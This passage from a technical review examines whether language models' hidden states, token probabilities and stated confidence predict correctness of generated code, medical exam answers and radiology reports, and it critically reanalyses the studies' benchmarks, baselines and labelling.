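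5. To score a new program, they asked the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code, took the last token's hidden state *h* and computed the projection *h*·*v*.

The resulting linear probe can rank programs for the same task, but its score has no natural cutoff for deciding whether a single program is correct.

### Picking one program out of four

Ribeiro and Devanbu tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HumanEval and on BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks make heavy use of software libraries. Each question offered the benchmark's reference solution and three programs, written by other models, that had failed the tests. They derived the direction from only 15 pairs on HumanEval and 46 on BigCodeBench. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each signal picked the reference solution. Guessing would give 25%. For stated confidence, the table gives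 the better result from two ways of asking the model.

| | HumanEval: token likelihood | Stated confidence | Direction | BigCodeBench: token likelihood | Stated confidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 |
| OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 |

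The direction beat the better of the other two signals by 8 to 24 points on HumanEval and by 13 to 29 on BigCodeBench.

On BigCodeBench, likelihood picked the reference solution only 5% of the time, far less often than guessing would. It was therefore highly informative, but it favoured the wrong programs. This is probably because language models wrote the three wrong programs, and models tend to assign high likelihood to each other's code. If so, a signal could do well on this test by detecting where a program came from. The comparison also did not include surface features such as length, which had explained the probes' success on free-text logic.

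### Ranking a model's own programs

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and Devanbu had each model write ten programs per task and used the direction to choose one. Because the same model wrote all ten, a program's origin gave no clue to whether it was correct. They compared this method with a random choice and with RankEF, a separate model that they trained on the test results of thousands of programs. They also tried a direction fitted on only five invented tasks, for which another model had written both the right and the wrong solutions. The table shows the percentage of chosen programs that passed their tests.

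| | Random | Token likelihood | Direction, same benchmark | Direction, invented tasks | RankEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 75.2 |
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
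| BigCodeBench, Qwen | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 8.2 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on the same benchmark did worse than a random choice for all four models. The numbers are small (Mistral's 1.4% is five programs out of 367), so this doesn't prove the direction was harmful. But the large advantage from the four-way test disappeared, as expected if much of it came from recognising the reference solutions.

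The direction from invented tasks did better, beating random choice in six of the eight rows and RankEF in five, though only a few of the differences were statistically significant. Choosing from ten programs is also only worthwhile if it gives better results than generating one. A single attempt by Qwen at a low temperature, a setting that favours its most likely tokens, passed 85.1% of HumanEval tasks, the same as the direction's choice from ten. On BigCodeBench, single attempts by Qwen and OpenCoder passed 7.4% and 11.4%, more than any of the top choices.

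Ribeiro and Devanbu report average gains of 21% on HumanEval and 51% on BigCodeBench over a single attempt. These figures seem to average over shortlists of one to five programs and to count a shortlist as a success if at least one of its programs passes. Longer shortlists help every method, and choosing programs at random gained 32.5% on BigCodeBench by the same measure.

The best argument for the direction is its price. Reproducing RankEF took 172 hours of computing, and fitting a direction took about four seconds.

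### How much depends on the recipe

In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (August 2026), Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested how much the earlier accuracies, which ranged from 41 to 63%, depended on the particular method used. They varied how they computed the direction, which tokens they read, how they worded the fitting and testing prompts, and where the fitting pairs came from. With four models and two benchmarks, this made 576 configurations.

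The only choice that was generally better on both benchmarks was to subtract the average hidden state of the failing programs from that of the correct ones, instead of looking for the direction of greatest variation. The original method keeps whatever varies most between pairs, which may be length or formatting. Its centring step may also hurt, because if every subtraction is correct minus failing, centring removes what the differences have in common, which should include any shared correctness signal.

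Everything else about the best method depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, the best method averaged the hidden states over the whole program and used a plain prompt. It picked the correct program 71 to 77% of the time, compared with 48 to 54% when it used only the last token's hidden state. On HumanEval, using the last token worked better, at 65 to 75%, compared with 50 to 64% for averaging.

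The fitting data mattered even more. When the researchers took the recipe that worked best on BigCodeBench and fitted it on invented tasks, it scored between 16 and 28% on BigCodeBench, about as good as guessing. Across all configurations, the source of the fitting pairs explained 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench and 18% on HumanEval.

Even prompt formatting may matter. The 2025 recipe scored 50 to 56% on BigCodeBench in the original paper and 40 to 43% in the new one. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced the published figures, but for their own experiments they built the prompts with tools such as the models' chat templates instead of joining plain text.

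### Pairs that differ only in the bug

Besides the bug, the two programs for the odd-values task differ in structure (one is a loop, the other a single expression), variable names, and how they test for oddness. Subtracting their hidden states combines all these differences, and with a few dozen pairs, some of the differences unrelated to the bug will end up in the direction. If the two programs were identical except for the bug, everything else should cancel, leaving a cleaner signal of correctness.

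Ribeiro and colleagues built such pairs by making small edits to working solutions, such as turning a plus into a minus, changing a constant or deleting a line. They kept the edits that made a program fail its tests, which left 27,928 broken programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

A direction fitted on the BigCodeBench pairs picked out the working original in 83% of unseen pairs, averaged over models, prompts and token choices. But among BigCodeBench's real candidates, it picked correctly only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a direction fitted on ordinary pairs. Choosing the layer on real candidates raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer explains only part of the failure. Adding versions with renamed variables and other harmless rewrites made almost no difference. On HumanEval, accuracy fell much less, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

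The researchers conclude that telling a program apart from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt. A random edit often leaves a line that doesn't fit the code around it, whereas the failed odd-values program is internally consistent but solves the wrong problem.

This could also explain why the direction did worse than guessing. If it tracks how naturally the code reads, it will favour fluent model-written attempts, which are always the wrong answers in BigCodeBench's four-way test. Token likelihood also favoured the model-written attempts on that benchmark, but much less on HumanEval, where the loss was small. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by replacing the reference solutions with passing programs written by the same models as the failing ones.

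### Trained classifiers: OPENIA and AutoProbe

With more labelled programs, researchers can train a classifier to predict whether a single program is correct. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called OPENIA, a small neural network that takes as input the last layer's hidden state at the answer's last token. The best layer and token differ from model to model, so much the same team built AutoProbe. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. AutoProbe takes the hidden states of four tokens (the first and last of the answer, and the first and last of the code) at a sample of layers, and learns a weight for each state. The weights add up to one, and a classifier uses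 the weighted states to predict whether the program is correct.

In the harder test, both classifiers were trained on solutions to MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems, and applied to solutions to HumanEval. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that only read the code. The first column shows the accuracy of giving the same answer every time, calculated from the published counts of passing and failing programs.

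| Model that wrote the code | Same answer every time | OPENIA | AutoProbe | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53 | 66 | 63 | 93 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79 | 65 | 71 | 94 |
| Code Llama 7B | 61 | 69 | 68 | 97 |
| Code Llama 13B | 59 | 64 | 68 | 95 |
| Magicoder 7B | 73 | 56 | 69 | 94 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 56 | 61 | 65 | 91 |

AutoProbe scored about four points higher than OPENIA on average. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, though, assuming that every program was correct would have worked better. A stronger model, o4-mini, was far more accurate than either classifier when it read the code, although HumanEval has been public since 2021 and its solutions may have been in o4-mini's training data. OPENIA did better, scoring 73 to 79%, when it was trained and tested on different tasks from the same benchmark. Bui and colleagues attribute the drop between benchmarks partly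 to differences in prompt wording, since hidden states also carry information about the prompt. In a preliminary trial, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 68 to 72%.

Scores are higher on repository code, where a model writes a function for an existing project, but calling every program wrong would have scored about the same. OPENIA reached 75 to 86% accuracy and AutoProbe 76 to 87%, while 75 to 88% of the programs failed their tests. Both methods beat o4-mini for most models, though o4-mini wasn't given the rest of the project. The classifiers' labels were still somewhat informative. Across their tests, Bui and colleagues found that programs OPENIA labelled correct passed at rates 50 to 250% higher than those it labelled incorrect.

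Choosing the best of several candidate programs is a more practical test of OPENIA. Its choices raised the HumanEval solve rate by one or two percentage points when it was trained on MBPP, and by four to six points when it was trained on HumanEval itself. On repository code, the gain was two or three points.

Both classifiers also seemed to transfer between programming languages. But the multilingual version of HumanEval uses the same problems in each language, so a classifier could have learned which problems were hard.

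AutoProbe's best results were for security, where it classified 82 to 91% of programs correctly, compared with 75 to 86% for classifiers that read only the finished code. The labels came from two automatic scanners, Bandit and CodeQL, so AutoProbe was predicting what the scanners would report. Anyone with the finished program can run the scanners instead, and a human security reviewer might disagree with their results.

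### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe's direction may mix several properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction is a feature that a person can name. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched such a dictionary for features that distinguish problems Gemma-2-2b solves from those it fails. They read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so a feature could predict success or failure but couldn't detect a particular bug.

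They concluded that one feature works well as an error alarm. It caught 98.5% of errors (its recall), and 70.3% of its alarms were right (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.82.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. The paper's percentages imply that the model failed 272 of the 388 test problems and that the alarm went off for 381. An alarm that went off every time would also have an F1 of 0.82. The feature's AUROC, which doesn't reward constant alarms, was about 0.6. When the researchers raised the temperature, F1 rose to 0.986, probably because almost every program then failed. The best feature for predicting correct code had an F1 of only 0.50 and responded mostly to formatting.

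Tahimic and Cheng also tested whether they could improve programs by adding a feature's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote. The best feature for this purpose repaired 4% of the failing programs and broke nearly 15% of the working ones, which works out to 11 repaired and 17 broken.

### What maintainers reject

In all of these results except those for security, a program counts as correct if it passes its tests. Open-source maintainers have a stricter standard. These experienced programmers review each pull request, a proposed change to the code, and decide whether to merge it.

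METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed 15 pull requests by AI agents for its *Research Update* (2025). It estimated that they needed an average of 42 minutes of human work each before a project could merge them. Those that passed all the human-written tests still needed 26 minutes on average, and never less than 15. Besides wrong behaviour, METR looked for missing documentation, inadequate new tests, formatting faults and poor code quality. Most of these problems don't affect whether a program passes existing tests.

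METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger study, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reported that the share rejected ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments, so newer agents that can revise their work may do better.

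Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so those tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. A probe trained on labels from these tests learns to mark some correct programs as incorrect.

Suppose an agent writes 100 pull requests, of which 60 pass the tests, and maintainers would merge 30 of those 60 and none of the 40 that fail. A probe that predicts the test results perfectly, giving every pass one score and every failure a lower one, has an AUROC of 0.79 against the maintainers' decisions. It does better than chance only because it ranks the 40 failures below the passes, and the tests would have caught those failures anyway. Among the 60 that passed, its AUROC is 0.5. A project with good tests needs a probe only for those 60.

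The gap may be smaller for the short, self-contained functions in HumanEval, which have no surrounding project to damage. Probe studies can't measure it because they don't include experts' verdicts, and Bui and colleagues list human assessment as future work. Ribeiro and Devanbu suggest refitting their direction for other qualities, such as readability, from a small set of examples. Maintainers' decisions could supply those examples, since a direction needs only a few dozen pairs. But accuracy has depended heavily on which pairs were used for fitting, so anyone who tries this should keep some of the decisions aside for testing.

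## Medical answers and reports: probes and confidence against clinical truth

A medical licensing exam comes with an answer key, so researchers can label thousands of medical answers without paying a doctor. Like a test suite for code, the key covers only part of what an expert looks for. It gives the best of four or five options, but a real patient's question comes without options, and a reply to it may be partly right. Even so, researchers testing internal signals on medical text have relied heavily on exam keys and automatic graders.

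### One exam question in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether a probe still works when the same medical content is worded differently. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US licensing questions, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles, producing 4,000 variants: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical-note shorthand, and colloquial internet speech. In the clinical-note style, a question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

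The researchers gave each variant to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last question token, using the textbook versions of 400 questions, and tested it on the other 100. The probe therefore classified exam answers, whose errors may differ from those a model makes when it writes its own answers.

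| What the probe had to judge | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Textbook style, as in training | 0.78 |
| Patient's language | 0.73 |
| Colloquial speech | 0.70 |
| Clinical notes | 0.63 |
| Medical specialties left out of training (separate probes) | 0.75 |
| MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | about 0.65 |
| MedMCQA, questions from Indian entrance exams | about 0.56 |

On average, the probe's performance fell by 0.10 on a new style, 0.03 on new specialties, and 0.12 and 0.21 on the two new question sets. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe is largely robust to changes in style and specialty but not to a change of exam.

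This comparison understates the effect of a change of style, because the researchers chose the layers differently. For each style, they reported the layer that did best on the test questions in that style, but for the new exams they kept the layer that had done best on textbook questions. When they used a layer chosen on textbook questions for the styles too, the average drop grew to 0.16, which is larger than the drop on MMLU-medical and nearly as large as the drop on MedMCQA. A hospital that had only textbook questions for building its probe would have to choose the layer this way.

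Question format explains little of the probe's failure on MedMCQA. Claude rewrote 100 of the questions as MedQA-style patient cases with the same answers, and the AUROC stayed at 0.56. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the probe fails because each exam's writers make up wrong options differently. If they are right, the probe has partly learned what a wrong answer looks like in one particular exam.

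The probe was also tested on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online and clinicians had answered. It scored 0.70 and 0.68 on the two larger models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the smaller ones.

The labels for the rewritten questions came from the exam key, so they are correct only if the rewriting preserved each error. Without an example of how to keep a wrong answer wrong, Claude tended to correct it without saying so. Two other language models checked the rewrites and disagreed widely. At the strictest threshold, GPT-5 Nano rejected 40% of the rewritten wrong answers in the test set, while Grok 4.3 rejected one. Removing the suspect questions changed the average drop in performance on a new style by no more than 0.002, so bad rewrites probably don't explain that drop.

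### Compared with asking the model

Mishra and colleagues' summary says the probe beat two output-side signals, entropy and self-consistency, by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC. In their detailed results, that range applies only to self-consistency. The probe beat token entropy, which was close to guessing, by 0.13 to 0.31. They measured self-consistency as the share of three extra samples that matched the model's first answer. This share can take only four values, so many answers tie, and more samples might have narrowed the gap.

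A better baseline was to ask the model whether the answer was correct and read the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". This is the YES-or-NO margin from the logic problems, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so it ranks answers in the same order. Its score averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 across the models. The probe beat it by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smallest models, tied with it on Llama-3-8B, and came within 0.01 of it on Qwen2.5-7B. On the two larger models, its score also dropped less than the probe's score when the style changed. The "Yes" probability needs no labelled answers. It also comes from a single pass through the model, before the model writes anything, which is an advantage Mishra and colleagues credit to the probe.

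The probe's scores were also badly calibrated. The researchers grouped answers by score and compared each group's average score with its share of correct answers. The average gap was 0.34, and a gap below 0.05 usually counts as good. Fitting a simple curve to convert scores into probabilities cut the gap to 0.14, but for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style it still wasn't below 0.05. For one model, the best cutoff between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A clinic that set its cutoff on textbook prose might flag almost everything, or almost nothing, in its doctors' notes. The probe also tended to reject correct statements containing negations, which are common in clinical writing.

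### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Users can also ask a model how sure it is. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had nine models answer 2,522 MedQA questions with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. They graded the answers against the exam key and compared the stated confidence with the probability the model had given to the letter it chose.

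The models nearly always stated a confidence of at least 80%, whether they were right or wrong. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70, and the probability of the answer letter had one between 0.71 and 0.87. GPT-4o was best on both. At the best cutoff for its letter probability, 98% of the answers above the cutoff were right, compared with 66% of those below. At the published rates, a reviewer who read only the 28% of answers below the cutoff would find 87% of the errors. That is a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoff on the same questions. The cutoff also rounds to 100%, so the probability is useful for ranking answers but shouldn't be read as the chance of being right.

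All nine models came out in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may state their confidence better. Language also affected the results. On exam questions from mainland China, the letter's probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b, the smallest models.

The method suits exams because a single token gives the whole answer. In a written reply, probability also depends on phrasing, and may be split between two words that would both be good choices. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026) tested short written answers to questions about medical images, using four medical models and three question sets. An automatic grader called GREEN compared each answer with a reference, and anything less than a perfect score counted as a hallucination. The average token probability had a mean AUROC of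 0.51, about the same as guessing, and semantic entropy reached 0.57.

The spread of the token log-probabilities within an answer did better, at 0.67. The idea is that a model that makes something up will give high probability to the filler words and low probability to the medical ones. Adding a measure of how much the image changed the probabilities raised the average only to 0.68. A one-token answer has a spread of zero, so the spread may partly track answer length.

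Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, report a much higher AUROC, 0.95, for answers to questions about clinical trials. Their classifier uses the full next-token distributions of several models, which count as internal signals. A language model with access to a trial database labelled the answers. In the training data, most of the true answers came from runs in which the model could read a summary of the trial, while the false answers came largely from runs in which it had only the title. The classifier could therefore do well by detecting whether the model had the summary, although its reported scores on other medical benchmarks were just as high.

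### How strong is the evidence behind a claim?

A medical claim can be true and still rest on a single small trial. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether the strength of the evidence behind a claim can be recovered from a model's internal representations. The study used 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 20,611 clinical claims, each with one of four evidence grades from high to very low. A linear probe on the hidden state of a claim's last token reached a median AUROC of 0.72. The probe identified the correct grade 47% of the time, while the models were correct 22% of the time when asked to state it, slightly worse than random guessing.

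Answering "low" every time would have been right 49% of the time, slightly better than the 47%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The probe's ranking of the claims is better evidence of a signal. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the true grades, compared with −0.03 for the stated grades.

About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically scores reports of trials for risk of bias. Official US recommendations and a published list of overturned medical practices supplied the grades for the rest. Tayebi Arasteh sorted the Trialstreamer claims by score and called the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. The grade therefore reflects a trial's position within this collection, which can't be determined from a single claim, so the accuracy comparison is unfair to the models. This doesn't explain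 why the models also failed to put claims in roughly the right order, even when the prompt included eight graded examples (a correlation of 0.08).

Tayebi Arasteh also trained a classifier only on the words and letter sequences in each claim. Its AUROC was 0.79, higher than that of the probe on any of the 22 models. Adding the hidden states to this classifier made its predictions worse for most models and better for none. The smallest model gave the best probe, which would be odd if the signal came from medical understanding. Probes trained on two of the three grading systems and tested on the third scored 0.52. The hidden states therefore added nothing useful for anyone who has the text of the claim. The study also found that the grades these models state are close to useless, which still matters to users.

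### Better than the average wrong diagnosis, but rarely first

Doctors often work from a list of possible diagnoses, and a signal that moved the right one to the top would save them time. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) tested one such signal on 392 published cases in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*. In 2023, GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had each listed up to ten diagnoses for every case. Two physicians had compared the lists with the final diagnosis in the case report, accepting any diagnosis close enough that the patient would have received suitable treatment, and a third had settled disagreements. The two physicians' kappa was 0.76, much higher than in most of the physician ratings described earlier.

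The score came from a separate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no part in writing the lists. It read the case description followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and the researchers calculated how surprising it found each candidate. If a candidate has *N* tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token given the case and the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

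A perplexity of 40 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean the text was more predictable to the model. Like other scores from a second model, perplexity is an output-side signal.

The median perplexity was 43 for right diagnoses and 133 for wrong ones. The next table covers only the lists that contained a right diagnosis, and shows how often that diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the wrong ones in the same list.

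| Compared with | GPT-4 | Bard | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the wrong diagnoses | 89% | 88% | 91% |
| The median wrong diagnosis | 74% | 68% | 70% |
| The best-scoring wrong diagnosis | 24% | 24% | 25% |

An invented example shows how the first and last rows can both be true. Suppose the right diagnosis scores 45 and the nine wrong ones score 20, 35, 60, 90, 130, 200, 400, 1,500 and 6,000, where lower is better. The right diagnosis easily beats the wrong ones' average of 937 and also beats their median of 130, but it ranks third, behind the 20 and the 35. The two most surprising phrases account for most of the average, but they don't affect which diagnosis ranks first, because the right one has to beat all nine wrong ones to do that.

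The AUROC for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones was 0.67, which implies a poor ranking. If the log scores of right and wrong diagnoses followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would put the right diagnosis first in about 23% of ten-item lists, compared with 10% for random ordering. The signal is therefore better than chance but far too weak to rank diagnoses well.

Sorting by perplexity is also much worse than keeping the models' original order. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 214 of the 340 lists that contained it, or 63%. Sorting those lists by perplexity would put it first in only 82, or 24%. The share would fall from 46% to 24% for Bard and from 42% to 25% for LLaMA2.

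Some of the signal may have little to do with the patient. Common disease names are easier to predict than rare ones, whatever the case. Hirosawa and colleagues built a predictor from features such as the length of the name, how common its words were and how many of those words appeared in the case. It reached an AUROC of 0.64, and adding perplexity raised that to 0.69. Scoring each diagnosis against the wrong patient's case would be a stronger check, but they leave that to future work. Case report writers also know the diagnosis when they write and may hint at it. Qwen may have seen some of the reports in training.

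### Refusing the questions that get unstable answers

A hospital could also use a signal to decide which questions a model should answer. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked GPT-4o each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and dropped the questions with high semantic entropy. A medical student trained by two senior radiologists judged whether the model's answers matched the reference answers, and the radiologists decided the unclear cases. Accuracy rose from 52% on all 706 questions to 76% on the 334 that remained.

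Most of this gain came from removing harder kinds of question. The filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, which GPT-4o usually got right anyway, but only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal. If it had kept the same number of each kind but picked them at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 69%. So about 18 of the 25 percentage points came from avoiding hard kinds of question, and about seven came from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones within each kind.

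Radiologists rarely need help recognising an MRI scan. On the abnormality questions, four of the 11 GPT-4o answers left after filtering were right. GPT-4.1 had 31 answers left and three were right, a slightly lower rate than before filtering. The filter also misses errors that the model repeats every time, as in the sotorasib example. Checking each question cost about 72 cents.

### Radiology reports, finding by finding

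A radiology report makes many separate claims, and a radiologist can't tell from a single score for the whole report which ones to check. ReXTrust, a detector introduced in the paper of the same name (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024), scores each claim separately. It works on reports that the model MedVersa writes from chest X-rays.

1. The researchers split the report into findings, each with one claim. "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" becomes three findings. (A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.)
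2. For every token in a finding, ReXTrust takes MedVersa's hidden state at layer 16, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and compresses it to 1,024.
3. A small attention network combines the vectors, so that the word "right" can affect how the detector treats "pneumothorax".
4. The network averages the results and turns them into a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that the finding is false or unsupported.

The researchers trained ReXTrust on reports for 231 patients and tested it on reports for 58 others. Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.60 for EigenScore, 0.74 for token entropy, and 0.80 for RadFlag, which compares a finding with other reports the model writes for the same X-ray. A version that scored each token separately and averaged the scores reached 0.87, so the attention network added very little. Combining ReXTrust with RadFlag gave 0.88 again, less than 0.01 above ReXTrust alone but 0.08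 above RadFlag alone, so the hidden states added a good deal of information beyond agreement between samples.

GPT-4o labelled each finding by comparing it with the report a radiologist had written for the same X-ray. A finding counted as a hallucination unless the radiologist's report fully supported it. Radiologists don't write down everything they see, so some findings labelled as hallucinations may be true.

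ReXTrust's performance also varied by type of finding. Among the findings it was most confident about, its F1 score was 0.91 for pneumonia but 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes, where a mistake can lead to an emergency.

None of the baselines was a classifier trained on the wording or length of the findings. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a benchmark, suggests that such a classifier is worth testing. Six models answered three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays: describe the findings, say whether a particular finding is present, and list possible diagnoses. Answer length alone predicted whether an answer contained a hallucination with an AUROC of 0.78 across all models and 0.908 for one of them, InternVL2.

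Long answers have more room for mistakes. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 27% in an answer with three claims and 65% in an answer with ten. But the figures also mix different kinds of question. Yes-or-no questions got short answers with relatively few errors, while requests for possible diagnoses got long answers that almost always contained an error. Length can therefore score well by indicating the kind of question. When each kind was scored separately, the AUROC for length was 0.79 for possible diagnoses, 0.65 for descriptions and 0.45 for yes-or-no questions.

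Even the 0.79 may have little to do with length. About two-thirds of the error-free answers to that question came from BiomedCLIP, which picks findings from a fixed list and averaged 128 characters per answer. The other five models averaged between 1,400 and 2,750. Knowing only whether BiomedCLIP had produced the answer would give an AUROC of about 0.77.

HalluCXR scores whole answers and ReXTrust scores single findings, so the 0.91 doesn't show that counting characters would match ReXTrust. The closest comparison is the 0.65 for descriptions, but those labels came from a different method. A more direct comparison would be a classifier given only the text of each finding. The text alone could help, because "no pneumothorax" is true of most patients, whereas a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung is a rare, specific claim that a model can easily get wrong. In the logic experiments,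 a probe given only the conclusion, without the premises, already reached 0.82. Until someone runs the same test on radiology findings, it's unclear how much of ReXTrust's 0.88 depends on information about the patient in the hidden states.

### Who decided what was correct

Clinicians or clinical trainees judged the models' outputs directly in only two of these studies, and both of those tested output-side signals.

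| Study | Signal | What decided whether an output was good |
|---|---|---|
| Hirosawa and colleagues | Second model's perplexity | Physicians |
| Wienholt and colleagues | Semantic entropy | Medical student, with radiologists for unclear cases |
| Mishra and colleagues | Probe | Exam key, after a model rewrote the answers |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Token probability | Exam key |
| Tayebi Arasteh | Probe | Mostly automatic scores of trial quality |
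| Hardy and colleagues | Classifier on hidden states | GPT-4o, using radiologists' reports |
| Wang and Li | Answer length | Keyword matching against labels extracted from radiologists' reports |
| Asadi and colleagues | Token probabilities, with and without the image | Automatic grader |
| Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues | Several models' token distributions | Language model, using a trial database |

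Humans checked some of the automatic labels. Two of HalluCXR's developers, both with training in clinical informatics, annotated 250 answers, and their labels agreed well with those from keyword matching (a kappa of 0.87). In Hardy and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had also sorted findings by how serious an error would be, and an expert clinician reviewed 60 of those decisions. The clinician agreed that all 30 findings GPT-4o had rated as serious were serious, but moved eight of the 30 it had rated as minor or unclassifiable into the serious group.

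## Radiology images: whether the model used the evidence

Detectors such as ReXTrust predict whether a written finding is true. Researchers have also tried to measure grounding, because an answer can be right even if it didn't depend on the image.

Some measures of grounding don't require a reference diagnosis, which makes grounding attractive as a stand-in for expert judgement. But a model can rely on the right part of the lung and still misread it.

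### Two ways to measure grounding

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, spreads part of its attention over the patches of an X-ray. The overlap method adds up the attention inside a box or outline that a radiologist drew around the abnormality. Large boxes collect more attention simply because of their size, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, corrected for area:

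attention ratio = (share of attention inside the box) / (share of the image's area inside the box).

A ratio of 1 means the model gave the box no special attention. Overlap is an internal signal, but measuring it requires a radiologist's box for every image. Even a high ratio doesn't show that the region affected the answer, let alone that the model interpreted it correctly.

The other method changes the image and keeps the question the same. Researchers replace the X-ray with a grey square or another patient's X-ray, scramble it, or cover part of it, and see whether the answer changes. This directly tests whether the answer depends on the image, and the signal comes from the model's output. But an answer can depend on the wrong part of the image, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. An unchanged answer isn't always a fault either, since the answer should stay "no" when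 one healthy patient's X-ray replaces another's.

### Attention and the radiologist's box

Software for reading X-rays often shows a heat map of the model's attention to explain its answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (July 2026) tested whether such maps point to the evidence. They used 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with boxes drawn by radiologists. For each X-ray, they asked MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model from Google, whether a finding was present. They then measured how well the top tenth of the model's attention covered the radiologist's box and three kinds of control box.

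Coverage was 3.7% for the true box, 4.2% for a box shifted to one side, 4.8% for a box of random size and 5.2% for a box far away. The uncertainty range for the true box was 3.1% to 4.4%, so the true box may not have done worse than the shifted box, but it did no better.

The researchers then hid each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how far this moved the margin between the two answers. The patches that moved the margin most tended to have slightly less attention (a rank correlation of −0.10). The correlation was also negative for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and for two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma. It was positive for LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect on its answers for attention to match. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive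 (0.06). Attention therefore looks more or less unrelated to what drives the answer.
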